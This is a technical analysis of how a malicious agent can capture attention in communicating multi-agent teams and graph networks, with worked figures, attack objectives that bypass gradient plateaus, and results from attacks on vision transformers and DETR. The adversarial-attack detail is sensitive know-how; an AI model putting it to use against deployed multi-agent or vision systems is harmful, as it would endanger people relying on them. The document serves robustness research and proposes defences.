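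It is less certain that the queries of a communicating team cluster as tightly as those of a language model. Language models may benefit from a default place to put unused attention, but a team that needs targeting has a reason to keep its queries apart, since an agent looking for red and an agent looking for blue have to listen to different teammates. Clustering is most plausible where agents share a goal or see similar things, but attention is also least useful in those cases, as in SHAPES.

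### Graph attention ranks senders alike for every receiver

In the original graph attention, every receiver ranks the senders in the same order, so an attacker doesn't need to find a direction that suits all the queries. The score can be written as

$$e_{ji} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_j + t_i), \qquad r_j = a_1^{\top} W h_j, \quad t_i = a_2^{\top} W h_i,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two halves of the learned vector $a$. The sender with the highest $t_i$ gets the most weight from everyone who can hear all the same senders. As Brody and colleagues note, no query can ignore that sender or push its score below another's.

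"How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?" illustrates the limitation with a lookup task in which each query node has to find the one key node with a matching label. Single-head graph attention failed to fit even the training data at any size tested. The paper's modified version, GATv2, reached 100% accuracy with as many as 100 keys.

A receiver's own term $r_j$ can change only how sharply it focuses. Take a team of ten in which every honest sender has $t_i = 0$ and the attacker has $t_m = 4$. A receiver with $r_j = 2$ gives scores of 2 and 6, so the attacker leads by 4 and gets 86% of the attention weight. For a receiver with $r_j = -10$, the sums $r_j + t_i$ are all negative, and the LeakyReLU in the original design divides negative numbers by five. The scores become −2 and −1.2, so the attacker leads by only 0.8 and gets 20% of the weight. Raising $t_m$ to 15 lifts its score with this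 receiver to 5 and its weight to 99%. With no limit on $t_m$, the attacker can take most of the attention weight from every receiver in its neighbourhood, whatever the receiver's $r_j$.

Multiple heads make the attack slightly harder because each has its own ranking, and the attacker needs a vector $h_m$ that ranks first in all of them. The attacker is also constrained by the lack of a separate key, since $h_m$ determines both the attention score and the content. Raising $t_m$ fixes the component of the value $W h_m$ along $a_2$, though the attacker can still choose the other components within the range of $W$.

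Graph attention is common in this field. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues list MAGIC, which uses it both to build the communication graph and to weight messages. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) shares its graph attention parameters across all agents. GATv2 and TarMAC's dot product both avoid the fixed ranking, but an attacker can still look for one key that suits many receivers.

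### When scores have a limit

Suppose now that every score must lie between $-B$ and $B$. The attacker does best when it scores $B$ and everyone else scores $-B$, which caps its weight at

$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{e^{2B}}{e^{2B} + N - 1} .$$

| Team size | Averaging | $B = 1$ | $B = 2$ | $B = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| 20 | 5% | 28% | 74% | 96% |
| 100 | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% |

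These figures assume the worst case, in which the honest scores are at their minimum. If the honest scores are 0 instead, an attacker at the $B = 2$ limit gets 45% of the attention weight in a team of ten. Capture is impossible when $e^{2B}$ is at most $N - 1$, so in a team of ten it is impossible when $B$ is at most about 1.1.

Large teams regain their protection when attention scores have a fixed limit. Veličković and colleagues prove that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, every softmax weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/N$ and $e^{\delta}/N$, so all weights shrink in proportion to $1/N$ as $N$ grows. The amplification factor therefore cannot exceed $e^{\delta}$, whatever the team's size. That ceiling is 7.4 for $B = 1$ and 55 for $B = 2$. The result also covers any transformer with a finite vocabulary, so it applies to a team whose channel accepts only a fixed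 list of tokens.

However, this protection may take effect only in large teams. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in two Gemma language models reading about 4,000 tokens of code, and found averages of 5.7 and 5.8. At a spread of 5.7, one key could win most of a query's attention weight until it had about 300 competitors, three times as many as in a team of a hundred. These spreads came from ordinary inputs, and a sender free to choose its key could produce larger ones.

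Designers can limit the spread of attention scores in several ways. In transformer-style designs, the receiver computes the key from the sender's vector, so limiting the lengths of the input vectors and the size of the weight matrices also limits the spread. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives a bound of $2\Gamma\Xi^2$, where $\Gamma$ limits the size of the weights and $\Xi$ the length of the inputs. Halving the permitted length therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. In TarMAC, the sender transmits the key itself, so the receiver would have to clip or rescale the key to limit the spread.

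According to Choi and colleagues, the Qwen3 language models divide every query and key in each head by its root mean square. In TarMAC, this would give all keys and queries a length of 4, apart from a learned scaling factor, and keep scores between −4 and 4. A sender could then gain nothing by lengthening its key, but the aligned key in the example had an ordinary length and still took 86% of the attention weight. In the worst case, one key can take 99.7% when $B = 4$.

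A tighter limit restricts honest senders as much as malicious ones. At $B = 1$ in a team of ten, a car that has just seen an oncoming vehicle can get at most 45% of any teammate's attention weight, and the mechanism loses most of the sharp targeting that distinguishes it from averaging.

### Why a search by gradient can miss the winning key

Attackers often look for harmful inputs by gradient ascent: they compute how a small change to the input would affect the result and then take a step in the most harmful direction. For attention keys this can fail even when a winning key exists. Differentiating the weight formula gives

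$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{jm}}{\partial s} = \alpha_{jm}(1 - \alpha_{jm}), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_{jm}}{\partial k_m} = \alpha_{jm}(1 - \alpha_{jm})\,\frac{q_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.25 when the weight is one half and about 0.01 when the weight is 1% or 99%. When the weight is near zero, a small improvement in the key hardly affects the receiver because the message still has almost no weight. When it is near one, the message already has nearly all the weight and can gain little more.

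Let $\bar v$ be the average of the honest senders' values, weighted by their relative attention weights. The receiver's input is then $c_j = \alpha v_m + (1-\alpha)\bar v$. A small change in the malicious sender's value changes $c_j$ in proportion to $\alpha$, while a small change in its score changes $c_j$ in proportion to $\alpha(1-\alpha)(v_m - \bar v)$. Once the malicious sender has most of the weight, the gradient through its value is strong and the gradient through its key is nearly zero. When its weight is close to zero, both gradients are weak. The key's gradient also vanishes if $v_m$ equals $\bar v$, because shifting weight between them then leaves $c_j$ unchanged.

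Lovisotto and colleagues found that in trained image models, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An attack that follows the overall gradient therefore mostly changes the content and barely changes the weights. Black-box attackers that learn from the team's reward can have the same problem, because small trial changes to a key have no visible effect while its weight is close to zero.

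The obstacle disappears if the attacker maximises the score instead of the weight. The gradient of $s$ with respect to the key is $q_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, which doesn't depend on the current weight, and Lovisotto and colleagues built their attack on this property. Maximising $\ln \alpha$ also works from a low starting point, since its gradient contains only the factor $1 - \alpha$. To target a single receiver, an insider with a fair estimate of the query doesn't need to search for a key, because it can scale up that estimate and send it as the key. If a gradient attack on a communicating team fails, it may have got stuck on this plateau, so the failure is weak evidence that the team's attention is hard to capture.

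## What captured attention does to the team

Winning most of a receiver's attention weight gives a malicious sender the power to do harm. How much it does depends on the value it sends with the key. As before, the receiver's input is $c_j = \alpha v_m + (1-\alpha)\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is what it would have heard from the honest senders alone. Subtracting $\bar v$ gives the shift that the attacker causes:

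$$c_j - \bar v = \alpha\,(v_m - \bar v)$$

The shift is the attacker's attention weight, $\alpha$, times the gap between its value and the honest average. Plain averaging would give each of the $N$ senders a weight of $1/N$, so for the same gap, attention multiplies the shift by $N\alpha$, the amplification factor. Honest senders have an amplification factor too. For example, a warning that gets 69% of the weight in a team of ten has a factor of 6.9, and attention is meant to amplify such warnings.

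Expanding the shift separates two kinds of harm:

$$c_j - \bar v = \underbrace{\alpha\, v_m}_{\text{false content}} \; - \; \underbrace{\alpha\,\bar v}_{\text{suppression}}$$

The first term is the attacker's contribution, and the second is the influence that honest senders lose. An attacker can cause this loss without contributing any content by sending a zero value with a key that draws attention.

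### Ten messages

Suppose each message carries one number between −1 and 1, where +1 means a car is coming and −1 means the road is clear. Nine honest messages, including the receiver's own, carry +1. The tenth comes from the attacker, whose aligned key of ordinary length gets 86% of the attention weight, as in the earlier example.

| Attacker's value | Receiver's input under averaging | Under attention |
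|---|---|---|
| +1 (the truth) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 (an empty message) | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| −1 (a lie) | 0.8 | −0.72 |

The lie lowers the receiver's input by 0.2 under averaging, and the receiver still gets the warning. Under attention, the drop is 8.6 times as large, and the input now indicates that the road is probably clear. With these limits on values, the attacker can reverse a unanimous honest report only if it has captured the receiver's attention. A single attacker can't reverse such a report under averaging in any team of three or more.

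Averaging compares less favorably with attention when only one teammate has seen the car. If that teammate sends +1 with a key that scores 3, and the other nine senders send 0 with keys that score 0, the receiver's input is 0.69 under attention and 0.1 under averaging. If one of those nine is malicious and instead sends an empty message with the aligned key, the input under attention falls to 0.24, still more than double the input under averaging. But the receiver's network has learned to react to inputs near 0.69, so losing two thirds of the signal may matter more than the comparison with averaging suggests. If the attacker also doubles the key's length, the input under attention falls below 0.01.

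Vijay and colleagues used independent sigmoid weights instead of a softmax. With these weights, an empty message would not reduce the weight on any other message. A false value would still enter the sum, but it would have to outweigh the honest values instead of displacing them.

### How an empty message silences a team

The same pattern of attention weights can have opposite effects, depending on the value vector of the token that receives the weight. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses of sinks in vision transformers. Some attention heads direct their weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so the head contributes almost nothing. Other heads direct it to a token with a value vector of ordinary length, which passes the same content to every token that attends to it. Both kinds occur in one trained model, DINOv2-G, where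 the first kind of sink had a value vector less than a fifth of the usual length.

Fesser and colleagues found that setting a sink's near-zero value to exactly zero made little difference to the model's final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary value disrupted them. An attacker that has captured a receiver's attention could likewise switch between silencing and lying by changing its value while keeping the same key.

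*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to explain the silencing. If no honest value is longer than $V$, then

$$\lVert c_j \rVert \le \alpha \lVert v_m \rVert + (1-\alpha)V ,$$

and an empty message leaves at most the fraction $1-\alpha$, here 14%.

A value that opposes the honest ones silences a receiver with less weight. If the attacker sends $-\beta\bar v$, its message and the honest ones cancel exactly when

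$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\beta} .$$

An equal and opposite value therefore needs 50% of the weight. If honest values use only a quarter of the permitted range, the attacker can set $\beta = 4$ and needs just 20%. The attacker can then silence the receiver without capturing its attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found a similar effect in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The sink token's value tended to point away from those of other tokens, and the head's output was smallest when the sink had well under 100% of the weight.

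A receiver cut off from its teammates' messages may not detect the problem. In CommNet, most learned messages were close to zero, so those cars normally receive input near zero. If attention teams learn a similar code, a car could receive the same input when a warning is suppressed as it does on a quiet road.

### If values have no limit

The best objection to blaming attention is that an unlimited value can also move a plain average anywhere, as in the example of the GPS coordinates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, studied a server that combines vectors from many worker machines in order to train a model. They proved that if the server uses any fixed linear combination with non-zero weights, a single worker can force the result to be any vector $u$. For averaging, it sends

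$$v_m = N u - \sum_{i \ne m} v_i .$$

If nine honest values are all +1, an attacker can make the average of all ten −0.72 by sending −16.2. The attacker must know the other values to hit that target exactly, but can shift the average a long way without knowing them.

This objection applies to TarMAC as published, since Das and colleagues state no limit on values. A sender with any positive weight could move the receiver's input as far as it wanted without a special key. Replacing attention with averaging wouldn't fix that.

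The difference lies in the size of the lie. To move the input to $u$, the attacker needs a gap of

$$v_m - \bar v = \frac{u - \bar v}{\alpha} ,$$

so the gap is smaller under attention by exactly the amplification factor. In the example, −1 does the work of −16.2. This matters if the channel limits values, if receivers check them, or if the attacker wants to stay inconspicuous. Even a crude range check would catch −16.2. The attention attack passes, because both its value and the length of its key are ordinary.

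Research on consensus, where networked agents repeatedly combine their values until they agree, also relies on such limits. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)* (2024) assumes that malicious agents never exceed a certain value, because the others would immediately detect any that did, and uses this assumption to bound their total effect.

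A limit on message values protects an averaging team well only if it is close to what honest agents send. Suppose the nine honest messages are all 0.1 and the channel accepts anything from −1 to 1. An attacker sending −1 brings the average to −0.01, which cancels the warning. Under attention, the input would be −0.84. With a limit of ±0.1, the attacker could push the input no lower than 0.08 under averaging and −0.07 under attention.

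Averaging doesn't meet a strict safety standard even with limits. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) requires honest agents' values to stay within the range of their starting values. When every honest agent starts at +1, an average of 0.8 breaks that rule.

No check on the range of values can catch every lie. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) points out that an agent can change its starting value, if no other agent knows it, then follow the protocol and never be detected. Averaging at least limits the immediate effect of such a lie to $1/N$ of its size.

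### When one vector supplies both key and value

The figures so far assume the attacker can choose its key and value independently, as in TarMAC. In other systems, both come from one vector. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses the sender's hidden state. *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018) uses the sender's feature vector and computes a separate key and value from it for each of several attention heads.

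Let $x_m$ be the attacker's vector and $g$ the direction in which it wants to push the receiver's input. Then

$$s = a \cdot x_m, \quad a = \frac{W_K^{\top} q_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad g \cdot v_m = b \cdot x_m, \quad b = W_V^{\top} g .$$

Moving $x_m$ along $a$ increases the attention it receives, and moving it along $b$ adds harmful content. If $a$ and $b$ point the same way, one vector does both without a tradeoff. If they are perpendicular and $x_m$ has a maximum length, the attacker has to divide that length between them.

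In the ten-message example, let a vector of maximum length score 4 if it lies entirely along $a$ and carry the value −1 if it lies entirely along $b$. The first choice shrinks the receiver's input to 0.14 but adds no false value. The second scores 0, so it gets only a tenth of the weight and the input is 0.8. The malicious sender's best compromise carries a value of about −0.54 with 76% of the weight, for an input of −0.18. The trade-off removes much of the damage, but the input still has the wrong sign.

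If $a$ and $b$ point in opposite directions, the features that draw attention to a message also make it true. A lie then draws less attention and the amplification factor falls below one, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that $a$ and $b$ will be opposed.

The trade-off is weaker when the attacker has a single target. Capturing one receiver fixes only one score per head and leaves the rest of $x_m$ free to carry content. Capturing eight receivers through four heads involves 32 scores, so coupling constrains the attacker more.

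Coupling also makes silencing harder. In Huang and colleagues' equations, a vector of zeros produces a key of zeros, so an empty message always scores 0 and can't attract attention. To silence a receiver, the attacker has to find a vector that the value matrix maps close to zero but the key matrix does not. This is easiest when $x_m$ has more entries than the value.

### From weight to action

*Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* describes attention weights as directly affecting how strongly a message influences the receiver's internal state and later actions. That is true, all else being equal, but several factors can prevent a high weight from leading to a bad action.

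A message's weight doesn't determine its share of the combined vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure a token's contribution to the output $o$ as

$$\alpha \times \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \times \cos(o, v) ,$$

its weight times its relative size times its alignment with the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first, while weight and alignment together explained 83%. When they included the first token, which often acts as a sink, weight alone explained only about 6%.

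However, this measure can miss suppression. In the ten-message example, if the attacker sends 0, the formula attributes the whole output to the honest senders, even though the attacker has removed 86% of what they sent. To detect such an attack, an observer has to compare the output with what it would have been without the attacker's message.

In TarMAC, the receiver's own observation also enters the network alongside the combined messages, so a car that can see another car in front of it may brake whatever messages its teammates send. Jiang and colleagues' agents pass their own encoded observations directly to the network that chooses actions, along with the combined features. Huang and colleagues instead add the encoded observation and the combined messages together, so an attacker that can guess the observation could try to cancel it. In all three designs, the receiver's own observation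 helps least when the receiver can't see the danger.

If a receiver has several attention heads, an attacker may not capture all of them. When the receiver concatenates the outputs of four equally wide heads and the attacker captures one, three quarters of the resulting vector is unaffected. The damage may be larger or smaller than a quarter, depending on how strongly later layers use the captured head. TarMAC has only one head, so its receivers have no other heads to rely on.

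Finally, changing a victim's action does not always harm the team. Standen and colleagues separate an attack's success (the victim acts differently) from its impact on the team. They altered messages in transit between agents controlling up to 20 cars at a traffic junction. The agents shared their observations without attention. One attack changed the victim's action every time but left collisions at 0.16 to 0.17 per episode, compared with 0.14 without an attack. Another changed it 99% of the time and caused 12 to 18 collisions. Cars in this task can only stop or go, so both attacks flipped the same choice, but they differed in which cars they attacked and when. A car that brakes on an empty road loses a little time, but it may crash if it drives on at the wrong moment.

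To do damage, an attacker must get a high attention weight from a receiver and send false messages at the right moment. The timing is easier if the attacker holds the receiver's attention throughout an episode, because it can send harmless values until a dangerous moment arrives.

### A second round of messages

When a team exchanges messages more than once before acting, as TarMAC can, each agent's second message depends partly on what it received in the first round. Whatever the attacker put into $c_j$ can therefore reappear in an honest teammate's message before any agent acts.

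To see how far a lie can spread, suppose all nine honest agents start at +1, and the attacker sends −1 in both rounds with 86% of every receiver's attention weight. Each honest agent's second value is halfway between its first value and what it heard, though a trained network would combine the two in a more complicated way.

| | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Heard in round one | 0.80 | −0.72 |
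| Honest values sent in round two | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Heard in round two | 0.71 | −0.84 |

The middle row matters most because it shows that after one round under attention, the honest agents retain almost no information about the oncoming car to share. Even if every receiver ignored the attacker in round two, they would receive only 0.14 from one another.

A lie can also reach agents that the attacker failed to capture. Suppose the attacker captures five of the nine honest agents in round one and the other four give its message no weight. In round two, one of those four attends equally to all nine honest messages, including its own. Five of those messages now have the value 0.14 and four have the value 1, so the agent receives an average of 0.52 instead of 1. The distortion comes from honest teammates with honest keys, so blocking the original attacker would no longer remove it.

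In networks where agents can hear only their neighbours, repeated exchanges also extend the attacker's range. Jiang and colleagues note that two layers give an agent information from two links away, so a malicious sender can affect agents that never receive its messages directly. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues say multiple rounds make agents' pictures of the team more consistent, but they can also make agents agree on false information. Some designs keep more of the original message. *Distributed Heuristic Multi-Agent Path Finding with Communication* (2021) uses two rounds and a gated network that merges each agent's first message with what it received. Those gates could learn to preserve the agent's own information, though nothing forces them to.

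Capturing the first round of attention may make the second easier to capture. When one sender dominates, every receiver takes in nearly the same vector, which adds a shared component to their hidden states and could add one to their next queries. An insider that knows the network's weights could in principle choose its first-round value to push those queries towards its second-round key.

Averaging also stops limiting a malicious agent's influence if agents repeat it often enough. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* explains that in standard linear consensus, one malicious agent can draw the others towards its own value by never changing it. *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for networks in which every honest agent has a path to such a stubborn agent. The final result depends only on the stubborn agent, whatever the honest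 agents' initial opinions were.

Captured attention pulls the team toward a stubborn agent's value faster than averaging does. If nine agents start at +1 and keep replacing their values with the mean of all ten, a stubborn agent at −1 turns them negative in the seventh round and brings them below −0.72 in the nineteenth. If the stubborn agent instead gets 86% of the attention weight, the others reach −0.72 in one round and −0.96 in two. Das and colleagues saw no benefit from more than two rounds per time step in the traffic junction, so an averaging team would have little reason to run nineteen before acting. Rounds add up over an episode, but a car also gets a new observation at every time step, whereas the agents in these consensus models start with one value and get no new observations.

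## Evidence from image and graph models

Vision transformers, which classify images, face a version of the same attack. They cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. The tokens then attend to one another through queries, keys and values. An attacker that controls the pixels of one patch resembles a malicious sender among a few hundred honest ones. The attacker can't set the patch's key directly and has to find pixels that the network turns into a suitable one. The main experiments date from 2022.

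### When one token can draw every query

Lovisotto and colleagues began with the artificial setting mentioned earlier, in which an attacker changes one random input and tries to win nearly all the attention weight from nearly all the queries. Each input $x_j$ has $d_k$ entries that vary around a mean $\mu$ with variance 1. Its query is $-w x_j$ and its key is $w x_j$, so a positive $\mu$ puts the queries on one side of zero and the keys on the other. The attacker may move each entry of its own input by up to $\epsilon$. Lowering all of them by $\epsilon$ moves its key towards the queries and raises its score with query $j$ by

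$$w^2 \epsilon\,\big(\mu\sqrt{d_k} + z_j\big),$$

where $z_j$ is a standard normal random number that differs between queries.

This formula explains the three conditions that made the attack easier. Larger projection weights $w$ magnify any change to the input. More dimensions and less centred inputs (a larger $\mu$) increase the part of the gain that all queries share, relative to the part that varies between queries. If $\mu$ is zero, the attacker's score rises with half the queries and falls with the rest. For it to rise with 95% of them, $\mu\sqrt{d_k}$ must exceed 1.64, so $\mu$ must be above 0.2 in 64 dimensions or 0.41 in TarMAC's 16.

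Trained image models appear to meet all three conditions. They have many dimensions by design, and their normalisation layers usually shift inputs away from zero. To check the first condition, Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, which is the most that the two projection matrices together can magnify a score. In the first layer, training raised it from 0.8 to 61 in the model ViT-B and to 175 in DeiT-B. In the encoder of DETR, an object detector, it grew from 1.3 to 7.9 in the first layer and to 50 in the fifth.

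However, singular values alone don't predict how vulnerable a model is. DeiT-B had larger singular values than ViT-B in all six layers measured, but it withstood the attacks described below better.

### One patch in an image classifier

The main test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. For each one, the attacker designed a 16×16-pixel patch that filled exactly one token and put it in the top left corner. The patch covered 0.5% of the smaller images and 0.17% of the larger ones. The attacker had full access to the model.

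A standard attack adjusts the patch's pixels over 250 steps to increase the classifier's error. It mostly changes the patch's value, because the gradient through the attention weights is small. That gradient is smallest in the early and middle layers. In the last of twelve layers, it was between a tenth and a half as large as the gradient through the values.

Lovisotto and colleagues added a term, called Attention-Fool, that rewards high scores between the patch's key and the queries in every layer and attention head. The version in the table uses only the query of the class token, an extra token that gathers information for predicting the final label. Both attacks in the table use momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier steps.

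| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Standard attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 (larger images) | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 (larger images) | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| ResNet50 (no attention) | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |

The attention term strengthened the attack most on ViT-B-384. The attack on ViT-T could not get any stronger, and the one on DeiT-B-384 improved by about one point. The term also made some attacks weaker. A version that counted all queries equally left DeiT-B with 19.3% accuracy, compared with 16.8% under the standard attack. When the patch was in the centre of the image, the class-token version raised DeiT-B-384's accuracy from 42.3% to 45.9%.

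The term hardly helped when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. Adding it raised the success rate against ViT-B from 42.7% to 43.6% but lowered it against ViT-B-384 from 23.8% to 22.4%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that such attacks need a different balance between the two parts of the objective. The method also depends on rescaling queries and keys so that scores from different heads are comparable. Without that step, the attack on ViT-B-384 almost completely failed, leaving accuracy above 82%.

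ResNet50, a convolutional network, looks much more robust than the transformers in the table partly because of the patch's position. With the patch in the centre, its accuracy fell to 31.1%, below DeiT-B-384's, but the patch also covered three times as large a share of ResNet50's smaller images. The transformers were about equally vulnerable in both positions. This fits the idea that attention lets one token affect all the others from any position, whereas a convolution starts by combining neighbouring pixels.

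*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacked the image patch that already drew the most attention, using an objective that included a reward for increasing that attention. Altering this one patch cut accuracy to about 6% for DeiT-S and 24% for ResNet-50. Most of this damage did not depend on targeting attention. Altering a randomly chosen patch still cut DeiT-S to 7.4%, and the attention reward lowered DeiT-B's accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%. Adding the reward without correcting for conflicting gradients weakened the attack, leaving DeiT-B with 63.5% accuracy.

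One likely reason for the small gain is that Fu and colleagues rewarded the attention weight itself, which barely changes when it is near zero or one. In Lovisotto and colleagues' comparison, ViT-B-384 had 47.8% accuracy under an attack using the Patch-Fool reward, but only 13.2% under the standard attack with momentum.

Which model was more accurate under attack also depended on the size of the permitted change. When Fu and colleagues limited each pixel of one patch to a change of 8 on the usual scale of 255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At a limit of 128, DeiT-S kept 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%. A transformer can therefore be safer against an attacker that has to stay close to normal inputs but riskier against one that doesn't.

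Attention in image models also responds differently to accidental damage and to attacks. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that attention helped models ignore naturally corrupted patches but shifted towards patches that an adversary had optimised. Smoothing the attention weights made the models more robust to adversarial patches. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, likewise describes adversarial patches as hijacking attention by increasing the weight on their own token.

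### Hiding objects from a detector

Attacks on DETR provide stronger evidence that capturing attention itself causes the harm. DETR finds and labels all the objects in a photograph, so an attack can make it miss objects far from the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues tested four versions of DETR on 100 photographs, with a patch of 64×64 pixels that covered less than 0.64% of the image. They targeted one key among at least 625, in the first attention layer only, and ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds more objects and labels them correctly. "Dilated" versions use a finer grid of tokens.

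| Precision | R50 | R50, dilated | R101 | R101, dilated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Standard attack | 34.9 | 17.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Standard attack plus attention term | 21.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Attention term only | 29.5 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Combined attack, one token restored | 51.9 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 56.6 |

With a smaller patch, on less than 0.5% of the image, the combined attack still brought R101 down to 3.3.

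The last two rows of the table are the most informative about the mechanism. An attack optimized only to draw attention, with no reward for wrong detections, hid most objects from R101. This resembles silencing a team with a key that draws attention, because the patch didn't need a value chosen to mislead. The attack was weaker with smaller patches, and against R50 it did no better than the standard attack.

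Lovisotto and colleagues then replaced the targeted token with the one from the clean image and left the rest of the attacked image unchanged, which restored nearly all the lost precision. After a standard attack on R101, the same repair left precision at 33.4, so the damage from that attack had spread through other tokens. The replacement shows that the harm passed through one token, but it doesn't separate the effect of the token's key from that of its value, because DETR computes both from the part that was replaced.

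### Rogue nodes in graph attention

Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias had raised a related concern about graph attention four years earlier, in *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018). They studied "rogue" nodes, which link to many others without belonging to any community, like a fake account that befriends strangers. They trained graph attention models on Cora and Citeseer, two citation networks of scientific papers, to predict each paper's subject.

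The model gave nearly equal weight to every neighbour of most nodes, even when a node had many, although it was expected to favour some over others. The amplification factor was therefore close to one. A rogue node became influential by having many links and receiving an ordinary share of attention in each neighbourhood. Attention failed to filter out bad neighbours, and averaging would have failed in the same way.

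To limit a node's influence, Shanthamallu and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One penalises the total weight that a node receives. If node $i$ gives node $j$ the weight $A^{k}_{ij}$ in head $k$, then node $j$'s total in that head is

$$T_{jk} = \sum_{i} A^{k}_{ij} ,$$

and the penalty is the average of these totals over all nodes and heads. The other term is meant to discourage equal weights by counting how many neighbours get a non-zero weight.

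Under a softmax, both terms as defined are constant, so neither can influence training. The weights each node gives out sum to one, so the average total a node receives is always 1. The second term is constant because softmax weights are never zero. The code presumably computes something slightly different. Squaring each node's total before adding the totals would have the intended effect, since the sum of squares grows when a few nodes receive most of the weight.

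In the experiments, 10 to 60 rogue nodes in Cora each had 100 random links, so with 60 rogue nodes the average paper had about two rogue neighbours. Citeseer had 40 to 80 rogue nodes with 500 links each. Averaged over 20 random trials, the regularised model was more accurate than standard graph attention, and its weights were less uniform. Shanthamallu and colleagues did not compare either model with averaging, and they gave the rogue nodes ordinary features rather than features chosen to attract attention.

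Graph attention does not always produce near-equal weights. In communicating teams, Zhai and colleagues observed too much attention going to a few core teammates. Near-equal weights in honest training are also weak evidence of how attention will behave when a node starts sending features unlike any in the training data.

### Attention and averaging on damaged graphs

More recent studies compare graph attention with simpler ways of combining neighbours, and the results depend on what is damaged. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses networks with two classes of node. A node's feature is a number with mean $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, depending on its class, and standard deviation $\sigma$. A neighbour gets an attention score of $t$ if its feature has the same sign as the receiver's, and $-t$ otherwise. Setting $t$ to zero gives plain averaging.

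They proved that strong attention helps when features are clear but many links join nodes of different classes, because the receiver can then discount neighbours from the wrong class. When the features are noisy and the links are fairly reliable, averaging wins. Noise in an average shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. Under attention, the variance keeps a part proportional to

$$\big(e^{t} - e^{-t}\big)^2 \sigma^2 ,$$

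which no number of neighbours removes. The weights depend on the same noisy features, so a receiver that is wrong about its own class favours neighbours that appear to share its mistake.

Experiments on real data gave similar results. Ma and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the features of three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Graph attention outperformed an averaging-style network at low noise but did worse at high noise. A model that averaged in its first layer and used attention in its second stayed accurate at all noise levels.

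Attention did well when an attacker changed only the links. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested eight kinds of graph network in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*. These included GCN, which combines neighbours with fixed weights based on their number of links, and GraphSAGE, which samples neighbours and often averages them. One attack, Nettack, made two changes to the links around each target node, and each network then trained on the altered graph.

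| Accuracy under Nettack (%) | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 65.6 | 65.4 | 28.3 | 72.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 59.1 | 58.5 | 76.9 | 62.3 |
| Graph attention | 81.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 89.3 |

Graph attention had the best result of all eight models on the first three datasets. Part of its lead over GCN may come from the attack, since Nettack plans its changes using a simplified GCN. Under another attack, Mettack, which altered 5% of the links, graph attention led GCN by two points or less on the three citation networks and by twelve on Amazon Photo. Both attacks left the neighbours' features unchanged, so attention only had to discount false links. Wu and colleagues warn that altered features could have a disproportionate effect on attention scores.

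In *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) altered the features in networks of 1,000 nodes and measured how well each model could still recover the communities. When they shifted the distribution of features, graph attention lost 69% to 85% of its score, and GraphSAGE lost 64% to 79%. They think attention may suffer because its weights depend on the arrangement of the features. This is weak evidence that attention makes a model more vulnerable, because the gap is small, the damage affected nodes throughout the network, and GraphSAGE differs from graph attention in how it samples neighbours as well as in how it combines them.

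Other studies insert new nodes, which is closer to adding a malicious sender. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) proves that under averaging, an inserted node's effect on a neighbour is limited by how much their features differ and by how many links the neighbour has. This corresponds to the earlier formula $c_j - \bar v = \alpha(v_m - \bar v)$ when $\alpha$ depends only on the number of neighbours. Attention removes the second limit because a node's features can change its weight.

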